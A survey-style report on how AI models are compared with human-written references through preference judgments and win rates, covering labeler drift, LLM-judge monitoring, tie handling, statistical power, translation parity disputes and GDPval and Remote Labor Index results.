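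A closely matched pair is also bad at detecting carelessness. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model in which a labeler judges a comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random. If careful labelers prefer the baseline 43 percent of the time, the overall rate is 50 − 7η percent. A fall in η from 0.95 to 0.8 raises that rate by only about one point, and detecting such a small change would take tens of thousands of comparisons.

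Liu and colleagues recommend giving annotators some items twice and checking whether their answers match. In their model, the chance of a match is 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2, where δ accounts for honest changes of mind. If δ is 0.1, the same fall in η lowers the match rate from 93 to 86 percent, a much more noticeable change. The alternative is to compare each annotator's choices with an expert's, but people can reasonably disagree about which answer is better. On three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 expert-checked items per annotator.

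### How raters change in practice

Some of the clearest measurements of drift come from tasks with right answers. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) reanalyzed the work of 2,571 people who each sorted 200 small images into ten categories. Eighteen of them lost more than 10 points of accuracy between the first and second halves of the session. Nine of the 18 had passed the attention checks, ten extra items mixed in to catch people who weren't looking. One worker passed nine of the ten checks, yet fell to about 15 percent accuracy around the 100th to 120th image before recovering. A handful of checks can easily miss a lapse that short.

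The 18 workers were only 0.7 percent of the total, so they had little effect on the dataset. The same lapse would matter more in a team of 20 labelers who each do a large share of the work. Preference data also has no answer key that could be used to find the lapse afterwards.

Developers can find some signs of fatigue in the labels they already have. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) measured how many times in a row each of three annotators gave the same label over a series of batches. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, and the trend was clear for two of the three annotators. Long runs became more common in the batches where agreement between annotators fell most steeply. If the order of items is random, longer runs suggest that annotators are paying less attention,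 although a real change in the mix of items could also produce them.

People's tastes can shift between sessions even when they look consistent within each one. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two annotators judged whether 1,000 uses of "rather than" in research papers were annoying. They unknowingly judged 80 items twice. One kept the same label for 61 of them and the other for 67, and few labels changed to or from "annoying". Yet the second annotator found 5.6 percent of uses in 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0 percent in the second, labeled on a different day.

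The repeated items could not reveal this jump because each one appeared twice within the same batch. To detect a change between batches, developers need to carry some items over or use a fixed pair. Zamaraeva and colleagues also point out that the items came in random order, so any drift affected papers from every source alike. Comparisons between sources were therefore safer than the absolute rates. For the same reason, developers comparing a new model with an old one should put both in the same batch, in random order, instead of comparing win rates collected months apart.

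In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report larger inconsistencies. They looked for contradictions in two datasets of human ratings used in research on training from human feedback. In one, PRISM, they found 44 cases in which the same person scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave the same chatbot reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

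This is evidence of instability, not of a trend, and scores on a 100-point scale may be less stable than choices between two answers. But in the other dataset, PluriHarms, inconsistency did not average out, because the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. If the share of such annotators changes, average judgments can shift even though each person is as consistent as before. Ghafouri and colleagues add that repeating items can't reveal an annotator who always interprets a word like "helpful" in an unintended way.

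Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that a whole workforce could drift together if stressful conditions or repeated exposure to disturbing material made labelers prefer answers that offer immediate emotional support. In one of their illustrations, 20 percent of the labels come from people affected this way, whose choices shift by 15 points. This moves the overall rate by 3 points, and collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the shift.

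Those figures are hypothetical, and the paper doesn't measure drift. Much of the evidence it cites about psychological strain comes from content moderation, where workers see more disturbing material than most preference labelers do. Detecting a 3-point shift with 80 percent probability would take about 4,300 comparisons per batch with a fixed pair, and the pair would work only if one side offered more emotional support than the other. There is strong evidence that individual raters change, but the claim that preference labelers drift together still rests mostly on argument.

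### Anchors for LLM judges

Many developers now use an LLM judge, a language model that compares or scores answers in place of a person. Fatigue doesn't affect its scores, but its provider can update the model without notice. If a product's scores then fall, the developer can't tell whether the product got worse or the judge got stricter.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates changes in the judge from changes in the product by using an anchor set of fixed answers with fixed human scores. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor, and the method records the gap between the judge's score and the human one. Product changes can't affect the anchors, so if the average gap moves, the judge must have changed.

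Li uses a betting scheme to decide when the gap has moved too far. The scheme starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets a little of it on each new gap being higher, or lower, than the original average. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets break even on average, and the probability that the stake ever reaches 100, the level that triggers an alarm, is at most 1 percent. Each of the five scoring criteria has a separate stake for each direction, so the total risk of a false alarm across all ten is at most 10 percent, however often the developer looks at the results.

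A separate monitor detects falls in the product's scores. When it raises an alarm, Li's rule delays attributing the fall to the product until a set number of further items have passed. If the anchors trigger an alarm by the end of that period, the conclusion is that the judge changed.

Li tested the method on chatbot answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset and on human-rated summaries from OpenAI's summarization project. Each simulated run had 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. The method used 200 anchors and rescored one after every five items. In one test, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more generous Gemini 3.5 Flash. The anchors detected the new judge in all 60 runs on the chatbot data and in 50 of 60 on the summaries. The method never attributed the change to the product, but a more generous judge was unlikely to cause a false fall in the product's scores.

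A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered the product's scores. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method identified the changed judge in 110 of 120 runs on the chatbot data and in all 120 on the summaries. In half of these runs, the product had also become worse. Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict there, reasoning that nobody can trust the product's scores until someone has checked the judge. A developer who stopped at that verdict would miss the product's decline.

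The number of anchors matters a lot. In another test, with a simulated stricter judge and a shorter waiting period, Li used only 50 anchors and rescored one after every 20 items. The method wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs on the chatbot data, because the main monitor triggered before the anchors had provided enough evidence.

Simpler alarms did worse on the same anchor scores. When nothing had changed, a standard significance test repeated after every new score gave false alarms in 75 percent of chatbot runs and 67 percent of summary runs. A version of the cumulative sum kept false alarms to 8 and 3 percent, respectively, but detected the more generous judge in only 8 percent of chatbot runs and 40 percent of summary runs.

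The betting scheme could in principle also monitor human labelers on a fixed pair, but less exactly, because Li can calculate the original judge's average gap over the whole anchor set, while a developer can only estimate people's original preference rate. LLM judges can also have blind spots like those of human labelers. Li pools the anchors across topics, so a judge that changed only on computer code, for example, would be harder to detect. If people's own idea of a good answer changes, the old human scores go out of date. Li recommends having people rescore the anchors from time to time, which creates a new starting point for the scale.

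## Calculating a win rate against human answers, and what distorts it

A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which labelers prefer its answer to the reference. Labelers sometimes can't choose between the two, and the rule for counting these ties can by itself determine whether the model seems better or worse than people.

### Ties and log-odds

Suppose labelers judge 1,000 comparisons. They prefer the model's answer in 400 and the reference in 420, and they call the other 180 ties.

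| How ties count | Calculation | Win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As wins | 580/1,000 | 58.0% | 0.32 |
| As half-wins | 490/1,000 | 49.0% | −0.04 |
| Left out | 400/820 | 48.8% | −0.05 |
| As losses | 400/1,000 | 40.0% | −0.41 |

A developer could truthfully say that the model "matched or beat" people 58 percent of the time, although it lost more often than it won. Headline figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional work, often combine wins and ties this way.

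Whether ties are left out or counted as half-wins, a model's win rate is above 50 percent exactly when it has more wins than losses. But the two methods can give very different rates. If 900 of 1,000 comparisons are ties and the model wins 60 of the other 100, its win rate is 60 percent without the ties and 51 percent with them as half-wins. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that ties were most common between closely matched models, so leaving them out makes small differences look larger. Developers can avoid this problem by publishing the numbers of wins, ties and losses.

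The last column gives each win rate as log-odds, which are useful because a gain of one percentage point means more near the top of the scale. Going from 50 to 60 percent adds about 0.4 in log-odds, as does going from 90 to 93 percent. A model that wins every comparison has no finite log-odds.

### Repeated judgments of one prompt

Suppose five labelers compare the model with the reference on each of 200 prompts, and the model wins 540 of the 1,000 judgments. If the judgments were independent, the standard error would be 1.6 points and the 95 percent interval would run from 50.9 to 57.1 percent, so the model would seem to have beaten the references.

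The five labelers who judge a prompt all read the same two answers. If the person who wrote the reference misread the question, all five will probably choose the model's answer, but their votes are little evidence of how the model compares on the other 199 prompts.

The simplest solution is to calculate the model's win rate on each prompt and treat those 200 rates as the data. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by √200. If the standard deviation is 33 points, the standard error is 2.3 points, and the interval runs from 49.4 to 58.6 percent, which includes 50 percent, an even match.

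A bootstrap calculates the interval with fewer assumptions. It draws 200 prompts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats and keeping all five judgments of each, and recalculates the win rate. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95 percent of the results gives the interval. If a handful of labelers made most of the judgments, the bootstrap should resample labelers too.

With the same budget, the developer could have bought one judgment on each of 1,000 prompts, and the interval would have been only 3.1 points on either side. This is a reason to collect one label per pair, as Stiennon and colleagues usually did.

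The correction matters only when prompts repeat. Lee checked it on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two unnamed models. Few prompts repeat there, and the correction hardly changed the standard errors.

### When a study finds no difference

An interval that includes 50 percent doesn't show that the model and the references are equally good. The study may just have been too small. Lee gives a formula for the number of judgments, leaving out ties, that a study needs to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference at the 5 percent significance level:

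n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ²,

where δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50 percent. A true win rate of 60 percent takes about 260 judgments. One of 55 percent takes about 1,050, and one of 52 percent about 6,600. If the true rate is 55 percent, a study with 200 judgments will miss the difference about 70 percent of the time, and one with 400 will miss it nearly half the time.

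Some real comparisons fall into this range. Lee looked at 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes each. In most pairs, one model was so much better that a few dozen votes would have been enough. But 6 pairs were within 10 points of an even match, and these typically needed about 500 votes. With 200 votes, a test would miss a difference of that size almost half the time. Close matches made up 14 percent of the comparisons in a set of generated images and 41 percent in a set of computer code.

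These shares show how often a null result would be hard to interpret. Lee didn't check which published null results were mistaken. Still, a model that is catching up with people will at some point perform about as well as they do, and that is when developers most want to know which is better.

More judgments don't always help, because all of them may share a source of error, such as an ambiguous instruction. If every pair of judgments has a correlation of ρ, an unlimited number gives no more precision than 1/ρ independent ones. With a ρ of 0.001, the limit is 1,000 independent judgments, slightly fewer than are needed to detect a 55 percent win rate.

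Developers who want to claim that a model is as good as people should choose a range of win rates in advance, such as 47 to 53 percent, and show that the whole confidence interval lies inside it. Even if the model scores exactly 50 percent, this takes about 1,070 independent judgments.

### Correcting for length

To estimate how their policies would have done against references of equal length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome. Its inputs were the identity of the two sources and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. One can write it as

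log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) + b × log(length of A / length of B).

Fitting the formula to the labelers' choices gives a strength s for each source, with the references counting as one source, and a weight b for length. The team then set the log ratio to zero, its value when two summaries are equally long. This removes the length term, so the win rate can be calculated from the difference in strengths.

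Suppose a policy beats the references 70 percent of the time, which is 0.85 in log-odds. If its summaries are 20 percent longer and b is 1.25, length accounts for 1.25 × 0.18 = 0.23 of that. The remaining 0.62 corresponds to a win rate of 65 percent. The values for length and b are invented, but the real correction was similar in size. It lowered the policies' win rates by about 5 points, and the best policy still beat the references about 65 percent of the time.

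The formula assumes that extra length helps every source equally, but the team's own results on news articles suggest that it doesn't. An extra 100 characters went with a rise of 0.14 points on the 7-point quality scale for the human-written highlights, but 0.87 and 1.28 points for two policies trained on Reddit preferences. The policies' summaries were only about half as long as the highlights, so they probably had more left to add. On the Reddit posts, the team also compared summaries at a range of lengths, and its largest policy beat the references at all of them, which is better evidence than the corrected figure alone.

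Length is also partly a sign of quality. If a summary wins because it has room to explain why the poster is upset, correcting for length discounts a real advantage. The raw win rate is a better measure of which summaries people want, while the corrected rate is more useful for comparing how well the model and the human writers use the same space.

### The translation parity dispute

Win rates also depend on who the judges are and how much of the text they read. Machine translation researchers have argued about this since March 2018, when a Microsoft team announced that its system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues had bilingual crowd workers score individual sentences from 0 to 100. The best systems' scores did not differ significantly from those of professional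 translations. The team defined parity as the absence of a significant difference, which makes a smaller study more likely to find parity.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators choose between Microsoft's machine translations and human ones. When judging how well single sentences kept the meaning, the translators preferred the machine translation 50 percent of the time and the human one 41 percent, with 9 percent ties. The difference was not significant. When judging whole documents, they preferred the machine translation 37 percent of the time and the human one 52 percent. If ties count as half-wins, the machine's win rate fell from 54.5 percent on sentences to 42.5 percent on documents. Someone who reads one sentence at a time can't notice that a name changes spelling halfway through an article, or that a pronoun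 refers to the wrong person.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) also found that about half of the Chinese test sentences came from articles first written in English and then translated into Chinese. Translated text tends to be simpler, so it is easier for a machine to translate back. On text originally written in Chinese, evaluators ranked the human translations higher than the machine translations, and professional translators saw a larger gap than non-experts did.

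In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues replaced overall impressions with a count of errors. They took translations from the 2020 round of WMT, a yearly contest for translation systems, and had professional translators mark each error while reading the whole document. A major error usually counted for five points and a minor one for one. Crowd workers had ranked several machine systems above some of the human translations, but the human translations came out clearly ahead in the experts' error counts.

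Expert judges, whole documents, text in its original language and error counts each favored the human translators. Together, these changes suggest that the 2018 result came largely from an easy test, at least for the systems of that time.

### Human translations in recent WMT contests

WMT later adopted most of these changes, and the human lead shrank anyway. The contest now scores each translation separately, so its results are ranks and average scores instead of win rates. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) used the expert error counts to show that human references ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Experts had marked at least one error in 19 to 87 percent of the reference passages, depending on the language pair.

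The references did better in the contest's main results for 2024, where they were in the winning group for 7 of 11 language pairs (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2024). The winning group can include several entries that the test can't distinguish, so being in it is easier than ranking first.

In 2025 the organizers deliberately chose harder texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human translations were in the winning group for only 6 of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the winning group for 14 of 16, and in 10 of those 14 it equaled or beat the human translation. The scores below are out of 100.

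| Language pair | Human translation | Best system | Human rank | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 1 | 5 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 1 | 40 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 6 | 4 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 9–11 | 6 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 9–12 | 1 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 11–13 | 39 |

The human translators and judges differ from row to row. Different sponsors hired different translation agencies, and the translations didn't necessarily get the editing that a published book would. The judges ranged from professional translators to students and paid crowd workers, and one person judged all the Czech-to-German translations. From English into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, Gemini ranked above the human translator with a score of 9.8 to 9.6. This result means very little because the judges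 considered both translations nearly worthless and agreed poorly with one another.

Scoring translations only by their errors can also hide what human translators do well. A researcher with translation experience rejudged part of the Serbian set, marking both the errors and the passages that sounded completely natural. These passages made up about 4 percent of the words in the human translation, 3.5 percent in Gemini's, and 1 percent or less in several other leading systems' translations. When they counted in its favor, the human translation moved from sixth place into the top three, though it stayed behind Gemini.

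The human translation in Japanese lost its first place in a new evaluation. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators rejudge 97 passages translated by nine systems and a person. The human translation came fifth when the judges saw one translation at a time, and third when they saw three or four side by side. The new study had different judges, clearer scoring guidelines and no fiction, so it's hard to say which change moved the human translation out of first place. The difference between fifth and third may be partly chance.

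For 2026, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to start from machine output and correct it, and planned to have no human reference for many language pairs. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, built substitute references for ten such pairs by choosing from the outputs of seven models. Human judges later scored some of these substitutes level with the strongest systems and others up to 17 points below them.

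*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an LLM judge that ranked the 2026 entries. Machine translations that people had corrected came first or second in every language pair where they appeared, with an average rank of 1.3. Translations that people wrote from scratch had an average rank of 13.3. The corrected versions may be better, or the judge's rankings may be biased toward text that follows the structure of the original, and only human judgments could settle which. A win rate against a corrected translation also measures whether a model can beat another model combined with a human editor, rather than a human translator working alone.

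### When labelers guess who wrote an answer

Labelers may work out which answer a human wrote. Most people are bad at this, but practice helps a great deal. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had people classify 300 articles as human or AI-written. The majority vote of five frequent users of language models was wrong about only one article. Preference labelers read model output for a living, so they are probably closer to these frequent users than to the general public.

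Believing that a machine wrote something can lower people's opinion of it. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) found that readers gave poems lower ratings when told that an AI had written them, whether or not it had. Without that information, readers rated the AI's poems higher than those of well-known poets.

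A modest bias against answers that labelers recognize as a model's can move its win rate from above 50 percent to below it. Suppose labelers would prefer a model's answers 55 percent of the time if they didn't know who wrote them. They recognize the model in 40 percent of comparisons, and in a quarter of those they choose the human answer regardless of quality. The recorded win rate is then 0.55 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.25), or 49.5 percent.

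Labelers can also favor a machine's style without recognizing it. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) reports that crowd workers gave lower ranks to human translations that diverged from a reference translation, and favored literal machine translations. Good translators often depart from the obvious wording, so judges like these penalize some of the skill the comparison is supposed to measure.

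Developers could ask labelers after each choice to guess who wrote the answers, then check whether the win rate depends on the guess. But readers in Porter and Machery's study tended to think that humans had written the poems they liked, so preferences also influence guesses. A cleaner test is to attach "human" and "AI" labels at random to a separate set of answers and see how much the labels alone change people's choices. This measures the bias when labelers are certain who wrote each answer, which is probably an upper limit on the bias when they only suspect it.

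### What a win rate above 50 percent leaves open

Even a precise and unbiased win rate above 50 percent doesn't show that a model beats the best people. It usually compares the model with one person's answer to each prompt, and some people write better answers than others. In Kim and colleagues' table, WMT's two human references for English to German ranked first and third of 16 entries in 2022, and sixth and ninth of 19 in 2024. Suppose a model is as good as a writer picked at random, so it wins 50 percent of the time against one writer. If five such writers answer each prompt independently and the model has to beat the best of their answers, it wins one time in six.

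The win rate also doesn't show how wins are spread across prompts. A model with a 60 percent win rate may have a 60 percent chance of winning on every prompt, or it may always win on 60 percent of prompts and always lose on the rest. In the second case, someone who mostly asks the kinds of questions the model loses on would be better off with a person's answers. Developers need several judgments per prompt to tell the two cases apart. Two labelers judging the same prompt would agree 52 percent of the time in the first case and always in the second.

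Rare but serious errors barely affect a win rate, because a comparison counts a dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one as one loss each. If a model gives harmful medical advice in 1 answer out of 200, those losses lower its win rate by at most half a point, far less than the chance error in a study of 400 prompts. There is also a 13 percent chance that a study of that size won't contain any such answers.

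## What the comparisons have found, task by task

Models began beating human references on short summaries in 2020. Over the next three years they came to roughly match hired writers on news summaries and assistant answers, and by April 2026 they usually matched or beat experienced professionals on self-contained office tasks. They still lose most comparisons with freelancers on whole projects. The results from before 2025 come from models that developers have since replaced, but they show how much a win rate depends on who wrote the references.

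### Short summaries

In the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers compare model summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by the original posters. Labelers preferred the summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters 61 percent of the time, but preferred those from a supervised baseline ten times as large only 43 percent of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, these results are 0.73 apart in log-odds, so the small policy should beat the large baseline in about 67 percent of direct comparisons. The team's largest policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, won about 65 percent of the time against the human summaries even after the correction for length.

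Labelers rated summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the top score to 45 percent of the largest policy's summaries, 23 percent of the human-written reference summaries, and 20 percent of the summaries from a supervised baseline of the same size as the policy.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) tested the same kind of model against stronger references. Mechanical Turk workers first judged the references that came with two popular datasets. One was CNN/Daily Mail, whose highlights had already lost to the first three sentences of each article. The reference for one article, about a £140,000 Hermes handbag, begins "Rare tote is so exclusive that it can't even be brought in store" and mentions Hermes only in its last sentence.

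The references in the other dataset, XSUM, were worse. XSUM uses the bold opening of a BBC article as the reference and removes it from the article, so a reference can contain facts that the remaining text lacks. Workers rated the references' faithfulness at 0.37 on average, where 1 would mean that every summary was true to its article. OpenAI's Instruct Davinci scored 0.97, but its score fell to 0.77 when its prompt included five XSUM references as examples.

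Zhang and colleagues then hired six freelance writers, chosen through a trial round, to summarize 100 articles from the two datasets. The writers earned $4 for each summary of about 50 words, which took them 12 to 15 minutes. The new references changed the results of the comparison, in which workers rated coherence and relevance on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Source of summary | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
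|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset references | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |

The model's lead in relevance was 0.95 points over the dataset references and 0.14 over the freelancers, who were ahead on coherence.

Five new annotators and one of the writers compared 100 pairs of summaries, each with one by the model and one by a writer, without knowing who had written which. They could call a pair equally good. The model's summaries averaged 52 words and the writers' 53. Overall, the annotators preferred the model's summaries as often as the writers'.

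The annotators hardly agreed with one another, though, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The model copied stretches averaging about 12 words from the article, while the writers copied stretches averaging about 2. Each annotator fairly consistently preferred one side, but that preference didn't always match the annotator's own writing. The writer who also served as a judge paraphrased heavily but preferred the model's summaries 57 percent of the time.

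The judges' tastes differed so much that another group could have produced a result in either direction. Zhang and colleagues concluded that summarizing single news articles may have reached its limit as a test, because good summaries differ mainly in ways that readers disagree about.

### Answers to questions

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared answers from an OpenAI model with two kinds of human answer. The questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The model searched the web through a text-only browser, saved quotations, and wrote a paragraph that cited them. Human demonstrators wrote their answers using a version of the same browser.

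Judges preferred the best model's answers to the demonstrators' 56 percent of the time and to Reddit's highest-voted answers 69 percent of the time, with ties counted as half-wins in both figures. The two results aren't quite on the same scale, because the team removed the citations for the Reddit comparison and used new judges with much shorter instructions. If they were, the demonstrators' answers would beat the Reddit answers about 64 percent of the time.

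Nakano and colleagues put more weight on the 56 percent. Reddit answers still looked different from the model's after the citations were removed, so the judges may have known which was which. Some Reddit answers also included links that the judges were told not to follow. Many questions on the forum get only a few careless replies, and people there ask for original explanations, which the judges were not looking for. The demonstrators, in contrast, were trying to meet nearly the same criteria that the judges applied.

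The demonstrators were at a disadvantage because each wrote a single answer to a question, while the model wrote 64 and a reward model picked the best. Judges preferred the selected answers to those of the same model without selection 68 percent of the time. Together with the model's 56 percent win rate against the demonstrators, this suggests that without selection the model, which had only learned to imitate the demonstrators, would have won about 37 percent of comparisons with them.

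Although the best model won on ordinary questions, it was less truthful than people on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. On that set, 75 percent of its answers were true.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a test of Anthropic's early assistant that involved less selection. Hired writers composed whole conversations between a user and an assistant. Anthropic removed the assistant's last reply, had its models write 17 replacements, and used the one its reward model ranked as the median. The median reply is closer to what a user would normally get than the best of 64.

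Crowdworkers ranked the writer's reply alongside replies from two models, one trained only to be helpful and the other trained to be harmless as well. They slightly preferred both models' replies to the writers', though Anthropic described the models and writers as roughly comparable. The writers' prose may have been good, but many of their conversations weren't realistic, and Anthropic doubted that people would get much practical value from asking an assistant for help in those ways. The result is therefore better evidence of how well the models wrote than of how useful they were.

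### Professional tasks in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used finished pieces of work instead of paragraph-length answers. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must write an illustrated procedure for handling reservations from one document of steps and another of screenshots. Other tasks call for spreadsheets, slides, legal documents or video. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five for each occupation. The results below are for those 220.

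These references are much stronger than Reddit summaries. The professionals who wrote them had at least 4 years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average, and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average, and reviewers checked each task an average of five times. The references also have a similar advantage to the photographs in image comparisons, because each task started from a professional's own work.

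Other experts in the same occupation served as judges. They saw the request, its files and the unlabeled deliverables, ranked the deliverables, and explained their choices in writing. A comparison took over an hour. For each model, OpenAI collected three attempts at every task and three judgments of every attempt, for a total of 1,980 judgments and about 2,000 hours of expert time. These judgments cover only 220 tasks, so the results are less precise than they would be if each judgment were of a different task.

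Pairs of experts agreed 71 percent of the time, close to the 73 percent that Ouyang and colleagues measured among labelers judging much shorter answers. Despite more experience and an hour of study, the experts did not agree more often than the labelers.

The comparison wasn't perfectly blind either. OpenAI removed model names from the files but didn't change the text, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have recognized the source. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok.

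Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 paper, won or tied 47.6 percent of comparisons. The experts preferred the human's work in the other 52.4 percent, so people were ahead even if every tie is counted as a win for Claude. Claude did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly.

Many of GPT-5's failures came from obvious formatting errors. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. OpenAI wrote a prompt that told the model to check its work for correctness, avoid wordiness, and convert its documents to images to look for visible faults. With this prompt, the squares disappeared and the model's win rate rose by 5 points.

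Patwardhan and colleagues also had experts rate how bad GPT-5's losing deliverables were. The experts rated nearly half as acceptable but weaker than the human's work. They rated about 29 percent as bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3 percent as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. For the remaining 23 percent, they disagreed with the first judge and thought the model's work was better.

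Scores then rose quickly. Patwardhan and colleagues' later conference poster for *GDPval* puts the top model at roughly 74 percent wins or ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gives 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5, along with figures for several rivals. All of these numbers combine wins and ties, so only the share of losses can be calculated from them. The last column shows the share of ties at which the model's wins would equal its losses.

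| Model | Wins or ties | Losses | Model is ahead if ties are below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 47.6% | 52.4% | never ahead |
| Top model on the poster | about 74% | about 26% | about 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (April 2026) | 67.3% | 32.7% | 34.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 80.3% | 19.7% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (April 2026) | 83.0% | 17.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 84.9% | 15.1% | 69.8% |

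Ties would have to make up about 70 percent of the comparisons to cancel GPT-5.5's lead, which is unlikely, but they could still greatly affect the size of the lead. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, counting each tie as half a win would give a win rate of 74.9 percent. The public leaderboard also reports wins alone, the default measure in the chart by Epoch AI, a research group.

The latest of these figures is for GPT-5.5, and newer models are stronger. The results tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for a model released later in 2026, include other tests of professional work but not GDPval.

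### Whole freelance projects

Seven hours of well-specified office work is only part of most jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) compared models' work with entire projects that freelancers had completed, such as product designs, animations, architectural plans and games. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI bought most of the 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork. Each consists of the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects took people an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost an average of $633 (median $200).

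The freelancers had done an average of 2,341 hours of paid work on Upwork. They chose which of their old projects to offer, and the researchers kept fewer than half of the 550 they collected. Both rounds of selection probably made the references better than the typical freelance job.

Trained evaluators compare the model's work with the freelancer's on a three-point scale. The lowest level means that a reasonable client would reject the model's work, the middle that the client would accept it and it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's, and the highest that it is better overall. The test's main result is the automation rate, the share of projects at the middle level or above, so ties count as successes here too. A second score compares models with one another, using the freelancers' level, fixed at 1,000, as the anchor.

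Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test's public leaderboard, reports 94.4 percent agreement, using the majority verdict of three evaluators. This is far higher than the 71 percent for GDPval, mostly because the models rarely succeeded. Two judges who each accepted 2.5 percent of projects at random would agree 95 percent of the time.

When the test came out in October 2025, the best system had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or 6 of 240 projects. By July 2026 the best rate was 16.1 percent, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research. This was the first result for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and it covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before evaluators could finish. The rate would have been 14.6 percent if the model had failed the other 22 projects, according to The Decoder.

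The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts the current figure for Fable 5 at 15.8 percent (38 of the 240 projects), compared with 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. The 95 percent interval for Fable 5 is about 11 to 20 percent. Its lead over the other two is unlikely to be due to chance, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are only five projects apart, and their order could easily reverse. All of these results predate GPT-6 Astra.

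Evaluators often rejected work for basic reasons. Of the failures analyzed, 45.6 percent involved amateurish quality and 35.7 percent involved incomplete work, such as videos cut short or missing files. Newer models fail less obviously. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and Fable 5's version looks convincing at first but has crude, rounded prongs. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was untextured and misshapen.

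GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9 percent of comparisons on GDPval and 6.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, although both tests count ties as successes and use the work of experienced people. The best scores on the two tests have risen by about the same amount when measured in log-odds, so today's large gap comes mainly from where the models started. The best GDPval score rose from 47.6 to 84.9 percent between the 2025 paper and April 2026, a gain of 1.8 in log-odds. The best Remote Labor Index score rose from 2.5 to 15.8 percent by July, a gain of 2.0.

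### Why some tasks fell earlier than others

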